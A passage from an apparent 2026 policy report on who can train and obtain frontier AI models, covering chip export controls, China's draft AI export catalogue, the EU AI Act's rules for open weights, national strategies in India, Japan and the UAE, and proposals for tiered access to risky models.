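Chinese factories can't yet make up the difference. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's main problem is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies a chip with data. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and if it has to rely on Chinese suppliers alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The new American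 rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design chips and have them made abroad.

China can still carry out some very large training runs. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*, 2026). It has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, but on paper it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in five or six weeks. Huawei's software gets less out of its chips than Nvidia's does, so two or three months may be more realistic. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of V4's training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* cautions that "training" could mean the expensive first stage or the much cheaper ones that follow.

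American controls are therefore unlikely to stop a determined Chinese company from building one model near the frontier. They restrict how many companies can do so, how many experiments each can run, and how many customers each can serve afterwards.

### Computing power from governments

Researchers and small companies in other countries face no such suspicion, but most can't afford the chips either. Several governments offer them publicly funded computers.

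In the United States, an official task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2023, with a budget of $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later, using computing time and services contributed by government agencies and companies. The full proposed budget would be enough to rent about 25,000 H100s continuously at $2 an hour each, the price Hyperstack charged for the chips in its K3 test. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025.

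Europe has larger machines. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, helped pay for JUPITER, a machine in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. A team using the whole machine could finish a GPT-4-scale training run in under four weeks and a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months. But JUPITER also serves climate scientists, physicists and many others, who would lose access to it for those four months.

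The EU has also planned up to five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If those chips were Nvidia B200s, the five sites together would have the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, slightly less than Anthropic was using in December 2025. That would make frontier training in Europe realistic if the EU builds them soon. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, so a delay of a few years could turn a frontier facility into a minor one.

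Under the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government instead pays part of the cost of chips that private companies own. By the end of 2025 it had arranged for about 38,000 of them, at less than a dollar an hour each. It doesn't spread them evenly. The start-up Sarvam received 4,096 H100s for six months to build an Indian language model. Assuming the same useful speed per chip as before, that is enough for 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a little more than it took to train GPT-4. A company without its own cluster could therefore attempt a model on a scale that only a handful of companies had reached by 2023.

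India also shows how much such a programme depends on American policy. If all 38,000 chips had been H100s, they would have used three-quarters of India's default allocation under the Diffusion Rule. That rule is no longer in force, but the US government could issue another.

Public computing lets more people build a model by adding another gatekeeper, a committee that decides which projects get computing time. The committee can favour research that no company would fund, but an applicant it rejects is no better off than before.

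### Pooling chips over the internet

If enough people connected their own chips, they could train a model without asking a government or a cloud company. The main difficulty is communication between the chips. In ordinary training, each chip works on different examples, and after each step they all exchange corrections to the weights. Inside a data centre, this exchange takes a fraction of a second. For a model with 72 billion parameters, a full set of corrections at 16 bits per parameter is 144 gigabytes, which would take more than three hours to send once over a connection that uploads 100 megabits per second.

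Researchers have made this practical with two changes. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging corrections, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023 as DiLoCo. The sites also compress the corrections they send. Compressing them a hundredfold would cut the three hours to about two minutes, and if the sites exchange them only occasionally, the chips spend most of their time training.

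In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of text using machines on three continents. This took about 6 × 10²² operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Covenant-72B, from early 2026, was the largest model trained this way when it came out. It had 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations by the same rule.

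That is eight times INTELLECT-1's training compute, but about a fortieth of GPT-4's and a thousandth of Grok 4's. The 750 rented H100s from the earlier example could do that much computation in 18 days.

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that training runs conducted over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, a thousandfold gap would close in five years. But the early runs were tiny, and a tiny run is much easier to multiply by twenty than a large one. Epoch thought much larger runs were technically possible and that gathering enough chips would be the harder problem.

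Home computers won't provide the chips for training over the internet. Each participant in a run like Covenant-72B has to hold a full copy of the model, plus several times as much working data, which takes a machine with around eight data-centre chips. Anyone who owns such a machine can already earn money by renting it out, so the organisers have to pay a competitive price or find many owners willing to donate computing time. Internet training does remove the need for a single owner who could refuse the project or shut it down. It would also be harder for a government to prevent a dangerous run if the chips belonged to a hundred people in thirty countries, though for now the runs are too small for this to be an urgent concern.

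### Starting from published weights

Retraining an open-weight model is by far the cheapest way to get an advanced system of one's own. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters on each token, so by the same rule of thumb, training it on a billion new tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁶-operation run. One H100 could do that much computation in about 430 hours, for under $1,000 at $2 an hour. However, K3 is so large that the job would need many chips at once, and each would do less computation per hour.

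A billion tokens is enough to teach a model a specialised subject or a new style. Larger changes take more computing, but still far less than training a frontier model. DeepSeek used about 147,000 chip-hours on 512 chips to turn its V3 model into R1, which reasons through a problem before answering. Training V3 had taken nearly 2.8 million chip-hours. Prime Intellect also built INTELLECT-3 from an existing model in 2025, retraining an open-weight model from Z.ai on 512 H200 chips for about two months.

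Both projects would fit under the remote-access limit. A Chinese company that rents 512 H100s in Malaysia can't train a frontier model from scratch, but it can extensively modify a model that another company has published.

The distinction between modifying and building a model is also becoming less clear. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released Composer 2, a model based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An employee said that about a quarter of the computation behind the finished model had gone into the original, and that Cursor had done the rest. If that is accurate, Cursor had developmental capacity.

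Cursor still needed the quarter of the training that Moonshot had done. Later training mostly strengthens abilities the original model already has to some degree, so for its next large advance Cursor would have to either run the first stage of training itself, which takes thousands of chips, or start from a stronger model that another company had chosen to publish.

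## How do China, Europe and other countries combine the two regimes?

Most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. Companies in other countries that start from published weights, as Cursor did, therefore usually depend on a Chinese developer's decision to publish them. In October the Chinese government proposed taking a larger role in those decisions. The European Union regulates larger open models more heavily. Countries without a frontier developer choose from what others will sell them or give away.

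### Why Chinese developers publish

Chinese companies have mostly been a few months behind the American leaders, so they can't easily charge the same prices. Many foreign customers also don't want to send their data to a server in China. If the developer publishes the weights, those customers can run the model on their own machines and researchers can examine it. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, writes that openness has cost these companies revenue but won them trust, users around the world and a well-known brand.

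A shortage of chips is probably another reason Chinese developers publish their weights. At the end of 2025, all of China had only slightly more AI computing power than OpenAI alone was using. Publishing the weights lets foreign hosts serve foreign users on foreign chips. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 fits this explanation, since it requires larger hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot before they sell the model.

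These reasons get weaker as a company catches up, because a developer that can sell its model at a high price gives up more by publishing it. Qwen had been one of the most downloaded open-weight model families in the world, but in November Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

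Inside China, the state already controls who may offer AI to the public. Developers work under strict content controls and a licensing regime, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Until October, a chatbot for Chinese users needed official approval, but foreigners could download the model behind it without any.

### The draft of 16 October

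Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. According to ChinaTalk, the catalogue has recently served as a list of technologies, such as rare-earth processing, in which China dominates world production and can use that dominance as leverage.

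On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to the country's technology export catalogue and asked for comments by 15 November (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, or Announcement 48, 2026). Twenty-three of the additions concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar panels. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), six of the AI entries are bans and 17 are restrictions, which require the exporter to get a licence.

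*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by Akin, another law firm, lists the entries in English. The proposed bans cover AI that generates malicious code, evades detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover high-performance agents for use in such systems, and models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data". The restrictions cover AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, several kinds of agent, the design of advanced chips, and software that makes more than 10,000 AI chips work together.

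The draft therefore treats finding a flaw more leniently than writing an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI had trouble separating the two in their own products. The Chinese ministries use technical thresholds to distinguish the two technologies, and exporters will have to work out which category a general-purpose model falls into.

The ministry's stated reason is security. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), published in the state-owned newspaper Global Times, argues that the risk comes from the uncontrolled spread of cutting-edge technology, and that every state may control exports for national security. There is some evidence for this concern, since researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. But ChinaTalk thinks the entries on frontier models, chips and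 clusters mainly protect intellectual property. That seems right, because a model can meet the draft's criteria for size or popularity without being dangerous.

### Three tests for a large model

A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

1. Training it took at least 10²⁶ operations.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
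3. It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, a specialised skill, number of calls from users, safety or training efficiency.

"Core technology" means the weights, important intermediate versions of the model, the source code, the architecture, and methods for making training or use faster. A separate entry restricts models trained on "important data", information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. It exempts important data that anyone may lawfully obtain, and models in which such data makes up no more than 0.1% and which meet further conditions. Both law firms list this entry separately from the size and ranking tests, so a very large model trained entirely on public text would still need a licence. The Straits Times' report combines them, as if a model had to meet both.

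Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, easily meets the second test but almost certainly fails the first. It uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, Moonshot would have needed to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek trained V3 on just under 15 trillion. According to ChinaTalk, which uses Epoch AI's estimates, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶ operations, and the largest training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵.

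The ministries took the first threshold, 10²⁶ operations, from abroad, where President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the abandoned Diffusion Rule and a Californian law all use it. The parameter count matters more for Chinese companies, because they save scarce computing power by building mixture-of-experts models such as K3, which use only some of their parameters on each token. A model with two trillion parameters that used all of them on every token would reach 10²⁶ operations after training on about 8 trillion tokens.

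No DeepSeek model meets either numerical test, because none has more than two trillion parameters or has come near 10²⁶ operations. A DeepSeek model could need a licence only because of its ranking. The draft names no ranking body, and existing ones often disagree. The ranking also counts how often people use a model, so DeepSeek V4 Pro could need a licence because it is cheap and popular, even though other models are more capable.

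Tom's Hardware reports that K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newer model, was the leading Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, but behind models from nearly every leading Western developer. It might be in the top ten on a list that gives each company one place, but might not be if the list counts every version of every model.

The draft rules would not affect the copies of K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro that people already have, because the draft excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, and both models' weights are public. Moonshot's unpublished training code for K3 would still need a licence. ChinaTalk points out that the exclusion gives companies a reason to release any model above the thresholds before the rules become final.

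### How a model may leave China

A restricted model can reach a foreign user in several ways, and the draft treats them very differently.

| Route | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| The user reaches it through a Chinese company's website, app or programming interface | No licence |
| A lightweight version runs on the user's own phone or computer | No licence |
| The weights are already public | No licence |
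| The developer publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| The Chinese company runs it on its own servers abroad | Automatic licence |
| The company gives unpublished weights to a foreign customer or cloud company | Ordinary licence |

The Chinese ministry regards a foreigner's use of a hosted model as a service, whereas the US government's directive in June treated it as an export. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) explains that a foreign customer who sends questions to a server in China gets answers but never holds the technology. The Chinese draft is mostly about who holds the technology. The US government was worried about what someone could do with Fable 5, and they could do it just as well through hosted access. Under the Chinese draft, a foreign customer could still use hosted access to distil a Chinese model, as American companies accuse Chinese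 developers of doing to theirs.

The draft could also change what Chinese companies sell. Hosting a model in China would need no export licence, while giving the weights to Amazon's cloud business under a private contract would need an ordinary one. Z.ai already sells its models through Amazon. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute expects the new requirements to delay or prevent some of these partnerships. A company that finds the paperwork too slow can keep serving foreign customers from its own servers, which also lets it cut off their access.

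The automatic licence will largely determine how freely Chinese weights keep spreading. The ministry promises that open-source exports will be "即报即出", roughly "cleared as soon as reported", according to 谢 and 黄's (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Colville says it is still unclear what this will mean in practice. Even if officials grant every licence, they will learn from the applications what companies are about to publish, and they could later start refusing some applications without a new law.

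The automatic licence would also apply only to restricted technologies. If officials decided that a new model was good enough at writing malware to fall under the ban, its developer could not apply for a licence. This risk gives developers a strong reason to make a model worse at hacking before publishing it.

One part of Announcement 48 took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, and must also register exports begun but not finished by 16 October. The duty applies when a company sells the technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

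In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, but the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. Under the new rule on foreign control, they could block a similar sale as an unlicensed export. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license.

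By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account's assurance that companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". Both companies completed registration in less than a week, which supports the ministry's promise of quick clearance. But the state has strong reasons to treat such prominent companies well, and registration requires much less of them than a licence would.

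### Since the comments closed

The official text has changed little since 15 November. As of early December the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue, so the bans and licences are still proposals and registration is the only duty in force. Akin wrote on 20 November that it was still unsettled exactly which technologies and activities companies had to register. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers published with the draft, the ministry's spokesperson said that officials had consulted the main companies beforehand and would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. If they do, older models will become free to export as better ones replace them, and the controls will cover only China's most recent work.

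The ministry can move faster. On 30 November it announced that exports of certain legged robots and their software would need a licence from 29 December, as Zaobao's *中国对部分腿式机器人及相关软件技术实施出口管制* reports. Chinese companies may therefore get only a month's notice of new export controls. The robot measure belongs to China's separate system for dual-use goods (products with both civilian and military uses), so it doesn't show when the AI rules will arrive.

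Ding and Anderson reported in mid-November that Tencent had removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They present these changes as a response to the proposed ban. The draft probably contributed, but Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned affected organisations before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before anyone outside the government had seen the draft. Alibaba may also have kept back its Qwen weights to earn more from them, not because of the draft.

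GLM-5.5, Z.ai's next flagship, could be the first real test of the rules. It has about three trillion parameters, so its weights would need a licence under the draft. Z.ai had planned to release it in November, but American limits on rented chips could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like a model with two to three trillion. If that's true, some models as capable as those the draft is meant to cover already fall below its size threshold.

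### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Since August 2025 such a developer has had four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

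Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, the developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and license the model so that people can freely use, change and redistribute it. Publication already gives regulators and product makers much of the information the documents would contain, but nothing about the training data, so the other two duties still apply.

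The European Commission interpreted "freely" strictly in its July 2025 guidelines. A licence doesn't qualify if it sets limits based on the number of users or requires some commercial users to sign a separate agreement. Kimi K3's licence requires such an agreement from larger hosting companies, so K3 probably doesn't count as open source in the EU, even though anyone can download it.

The exemption lapses for models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though a developer can try to show that its model is an exception. On top of the four basic duties, the developer must then:

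- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft.

There is a good argument for ending the exemption at this point. The basic exemption exists because openness provides information, but information about a dangerous model doesn't make it safe. The developer also has to fix the model before release, because afterwards it can't control the copies. The Act's introductory text gives this as a reason for developers to tell the Commission early about models they plan to publish. The duty to protect against theft is odd for an open-weight model because it stops mattering at release, but before then a thief could take a model that the developer hasn't finished testing.

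The EU's threshold for training compute is a tenth of China's. The most compute any Chinese developer had used to train a model by October was about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is twice the amount that triggers the EU's extra duties and a fifth of the amount that would trigger the first Chinese test. K3 would have passed the EU's threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many it used, but DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly that many in 2024, so K3 is very likely above the threshold.

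The rules also cover Europe's own developers. Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large 2, a French model from 2024, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A company that only adapts somebody else's model is usually exempt from a model developer's duties. Under the guidelines, it takes them on only if its own training uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

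The Commission's powers to order a model withdrawn and to fine its developer work much better against a hosted model than against published weights. If the Commission ordered Moonshot to withdraw K3, the company could stop offering the weights, but copies already downloaded in Europe would keep running. A fine is also less of a threat to a company that earns little in Europe and has no offices there. For published weights, the AI Act mainly affects what developers do before release, and only if they care about selling in Europe.

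### What Europe can get from America

European institutions have also tried to obtain the American models that aren't on general sale. The AI Act does little to help, because it lets the Commission inspect a model for compliance but gives no European hospital or power company the right to use that model to search its own code for flaws.

European organisations have to ask for access, and at Anthropic's highest tier a European grid operator now needs approval from both a foreign company and a foreign state. The European members of Project Glasswing had little protection from their original approval in June, when selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before they did.

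Britain has gained more access by helping the American developers. Its AI Security Institute tests their models' safeguards and hacking ability, and had access to Fable 5 before the public did. Other governments could do the same if they were willing to pay for a team of that quality. But the institute's access is for evaluation, and doesn't let British companies use the models to protect themselves.

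Europe's other option is to supply itself. Mistral, a French company, has published capable models since 2023. Its Large 3 model, from December 2025, has 675 billion parameters and a licence that allows almost any use. Mistral has since released Large 4, also with open weights. A European ministry can run such a model without permission from Washington or Beijing. Mistral still trains on Nvidia's chips, though, and has joined Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that have pooled data, research and computing power since March to build open models. The open-weight models closest to the frontier in this year's comparisons have mostly been Chinese, so a European buyer who wants a European supplier may have to accept a weaker model.

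### How India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have chosen

A country without a frontier developer can negotiate for access to someone else's model, adapt published weights or fund the development of a domestic model. India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have each done all three, in different proportions.

India has put most of its public effort into domestic models. Sarvam, the start-up that trains on government-funded chips, began by retraining the weights of Mistral Small for Indian languages, which produced Sarvam-M in May 2025. In February 2026 it presented two models trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters. Indian businesses also still use DeepSeek and Qwen. The country's technology minister said in January 2025 that Indian servers would host DeepSeek's model, which would keep the data in India. Shivam writes that the Chinese draft now leaves those businesses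 unsure about future versions, but not about the ones they already have.

This order makes sense for a country with many languages and a limited budget. Sarvam adapted a small European model first, so it could learn what Indian users needed before it spent months of computing time. A model with 105 billion parameters is cheap enough for many Indian organisations to run, but India still buys hosted access from American companies because the hardest work requires a frontier model.

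Japan has relied more on partnerships between companies. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set up a joint venture with OpenAI in 2025 to sell OpenAI's models to Japanese businesses. The economy ministry also helps domestic developers pay for computing power through a programme called GENIAC. One participant, ABEJA, used this public support to adapt Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to Japanese. The telecoms company NTT instead trained its own model, tsuzumi 2, from scratch and made it small enough to run on a single chip.

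The United Arab Emirates has bargained hardest for chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At normal efficiency, that many chips working together could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. OpenAI is also a partner in a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. The country has its own open-weight models too, including the Falcon series, which began in 2023. But an Abu Dhabi university built K2 Think, a reasoning model it released in September 2025, on Qwen.

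The United Arab Emirates trains AI models on American chips and has built on the weights of Chinese models, and the American and Chinese governments could each object to the other's role. American officials attached security conditions to the chips partly because they feared that Chinese companies might use them. The arrangement gives Abu Dhabi more computing power than India or Japan could expect from public programmes, but the United States can stop further deliveries at any time.

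### After the June suspension

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to build, run and govern AI without depending on another state's permission. Before June, people who wanted governments to fund it could only warn that an American company or president might cut a country off. In June, foreign users of Fable 5 lost access because of their nationality, under a directive that made no distinction between Canada and China.

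The suspension was also fairly mild. It lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. A company whose programmers had to use Opus 4.8 for the second half of June lost some productivity, but few businesses would pay for a national frontier model to avoid that. The stronger argument for sovereignty is that in a real dispute, perhaps over trade or a war, a government might impose a longer suspension and put pressure on another country by cutting off AI access for its hospitals and banks. That is easier to imagine after June, when the legal and technical steps took one evening.

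Most of the protection against this is cheap. A ministry can keep a good open-weight model on its own machines and practise switching to it. Even the hardware to run Kimi K3 is a small expense for a government, and the model will remain available however long the dispute lasts.

Storing copies of models doesn't give a country the ability to build them, and the copies gradually fall behind newer models. A national training programme slows that decline, but it costs far more and still needs imported chips. The American rule of November requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia and four other countries and, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), includes a way to add more. A plan for full independence in India or Indonesia would therefore still depend on American hardware.

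### Depending on Chinese weights

For many countries, the obvious backup for an American model is a Chinese one, because Chinese models are good and free. A country that stores a copy of Moonshot's K3 can keep using it whatever Moonshot or the Chinese government does next.

Access to the next model is less certain. Under the draft, the best new Chinese weights would need a licence, because the tests for requiring one are based on a model's size and ranking. Officials would grant licences automatically at first, but a country that had built its public services expecting a new Kimi every six months would depend on them continuing to do so. China could also use access to reward its friends. The ministry has said that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, will get more help with the exports they need to build up their own AI. A government outside the organisation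 might reasonably wonder what it will lose by staying out.

The US government also influences Chinese weights by limiting the chips that Chinese developers can rent. Moonshot thinks its usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. It has been looking for more capacity in Europe, but the new American rule also covers data centres there. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says the effect will differ between companies. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

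A country that replaces American hosted models with Chinese open weights is better off today, because no one can take away its copy. But for future models it now depends on the Chinese government, and still partly on the American one. It also can't check what data the model was trained on, which is a problem with nearly all open weights but matters more when the developer works under state censorship.

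Using several suppliers reduces the risk. A government that keeps models from Mistral, Moonshot and an American developer ready to use would be left without one only if all three failed at once. The Nemotron Coalition, which includes Sarvam as well as Mistral, may add another source. Nvidia leads the coalition and sells the chips on which most of the resulting models will run, so its members are choosing to depend on a supplier that most of them already needed.

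| Region | Chips | Weights | Hosted models | Building its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Own chips in limited numbers; US licences for the best ones and for large rentals abroad | Developers may publish; under the draft, automatic licences for the largest and highest-ranked models | Own models, under state licensing at home; open to foreigners without an export licence | Several developers near the frontier |
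| European Union | Imports, mostly American designs | Free to publish; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | US models on general sale; restricted ones only with approval from the developer and, at the top tier, a US government review | Mistral, behind the frontier |
| India | Imports, with public subsidies for renting them | Uses Chinese and European weights; publishes its own | US models on general sale | Sarvam, with smaller models |
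| Japan | Imports, with public support for developers | Adapts Chinese and other weights | US models, partly through SoftBank's venture with OpenAI | Smaller models, such as NTT's |
| United Arab Emirates | Large purchases under US licences | Publishes Falcon; has also built on Qwen | US models, with OpenAI as a partner in a local data centre | Has enough chips for large runs if the US keeps approving them |

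## How can both regimes run side by side inside one country?

A ministry that buys hosted access for its hardest work and keeps an open-weight model as a backup already uses both regimes. In most countries nobody planned this combination. Some developers published their models, others didn't, and users used what was available. Several research groups have proposed dividing access deliberately, and people who work on biological models have gone furthest in trying it.

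### Four ways to divide access

A developer can divide access by capability, giving away a weaker model and keeping a stronger one on its servers. EvolutionaryScale, which builds models of proteins, offers ESM3 through a hosted interface and openly provides a smaller version for academic research, according to *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are similarly two versions of a single model, with Fable weaker only on restricted subjects.

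One way to run both regimes is to give some users more access to the same model than others. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, through a hosted interface, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

Division by time gives selected people a head start, as in a defender-first window. In division by data, the developer leaves sensitive material out of the training data so that the model it publishes never learns it.

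Each method can fail. Dividing access by capability works only as well as the test used to identify dangerous models. Dividing it by user can fail if an impostor gets access or an approved user passes the model on. A head start achieves little if its recipients can't use it in time, which was Project Glasswing's problem with open-source maintainers. Leaving data out of training stops working if someone can easily put the missing knowledge back.

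### Who would decide, and on what test

In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed "differential access" to give cyber defenders an advantage over attackers. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes it as promoting access among defenders while limiting the capabilities that could threaten national security. Under the proposal, a developer first rates its model's hacking skills on a scale from none to those of a well-resourced state, using the highest rating in any area. It then rates possible users on how much depends on them and how safely they could handle the model. The developer promotes access to a weak model for everyone. For a stronger model, it checks users and gives them different levels of access, and for the strongest, it gives access only to a chosen few.

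The proposal is unusual because it covers defenders who couldn't use the model even if they had it. A small water company matters a great deal but may have no security staff. IAPS suggests that a specialist firm could run the model for such a company, which would get the protection without handling the model.

The access schemes of 2026 resemble this plan, but IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* points out that developers design them without seeing the classified intelligence that governments have, and that federal agencies and critical infrastructure seemed less involved. In Lawfare, the researchers who coined the term complained that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning access into better defence where organisations most needed it. Anthropic has since added power, water and healthcare suppliers to Glasswing, which addresses the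 complaint about who was invited but not the one about what they can do with the model.

In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company AISLE, makes the broader objection that restricting these models can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. AISLE competes with the restricted models, but the risk is real, and IAPS accepts it in its proposal. Any scheme that rewards good security will tend to favour organisations that could already afford it.

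Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, would instead keep the weights of most models public. Before releasing a model openly, developers would have to show that it meets safety thresholds set by government AI safety institutes. A scientifically valuable model that did not meet them would go to researchers with verified credentials, much as dbGaP, an American archive of genetic studies, and the UK Biobank release medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, without taking its weights.

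They want a common threshold because companies don't agree on one. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, and kept it closed. Within months anyone could download an updated DeepSeek R1, which scored higher on a general benchmark. They acknowledge that a general score is weak evidence of whether a model can help make weapons. R1 may have been harmless in this respect, but no outside body was responsible for checking.

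In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) name their three tiers of access after what people use them for. Models for learning are deliberately limited and free to download. Models for exploration serve researchers and businesses, who increasingly have to register and identify themselves as the models get stronger. Frontier models are available only to vetted organisations, and nobody may publish the models' weights.

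A model's tier depends on its capability, how independently it acts, how much damage it could do in its field, and its declared purpose together with evidence of its safety. The highest result determines the tier, so a company can't get a powerful agent into the learning tier by calling it a teaching aid. Toh and Jain would have an independent body assign the tiers, because developers who grade themselves lack outside checks and laws are slow and coarse. They imagine an international standards organisation doing for AI access what the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. This comparison is a little too favourable, because companies follow internet standards to make their products connect, whereas a company that ignored an access tier would sell more.

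The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in 2026, leaves the decision with the developer. The developer sorts its model into one of three zones:

- green, where it may publish the weights;
- yellow, where it should release the model in stages or only to vetted users;
- red, where it suspends the release.

To choose a zone, the developer considers how people might deploy the model, who might misuse it and what it could do if an expert retrained it. The developer then weighs the potential harm against society's ability to withstand it. The same model could therefore be green one year and yellow another, depending on society's defences. The framework also sets a lower risk threshold for open weights than for hosted models, because hosting reduces some of the risk.

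Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 is an example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.ai offered hosted access more widely, and it published the weights last. This order is sensible, but it also shows a limit of the yellow zone, because a staged release that always ends in publication only delays public access to the weights.

| Proposal | Who decides | Test | What happens when the capability spreads |
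|---|---|---|---|
| Differential access (IAPS) | The developer | The model's hacking skill, and the user's importance and security | The developer can promote the model widely once open ones match it |
| Tiered release (Özcan and colleagues) | The developer, against thresholds from safety institutes | Demonstrated safety in specific threat scenarios | Nobody can recall the model, so governments rely on monitoring and preparation |
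| Three tiers by purpose (Toh and Jain) | An independent body | Highest result on four measures | The tier stays the same, since none of the measures counts substitutes |
| Three zones (Z.ai and Concordia AI) | The developer | Worst-case ability and added risk, against society's resilience | Models well below the closed frontier get lighter checks |

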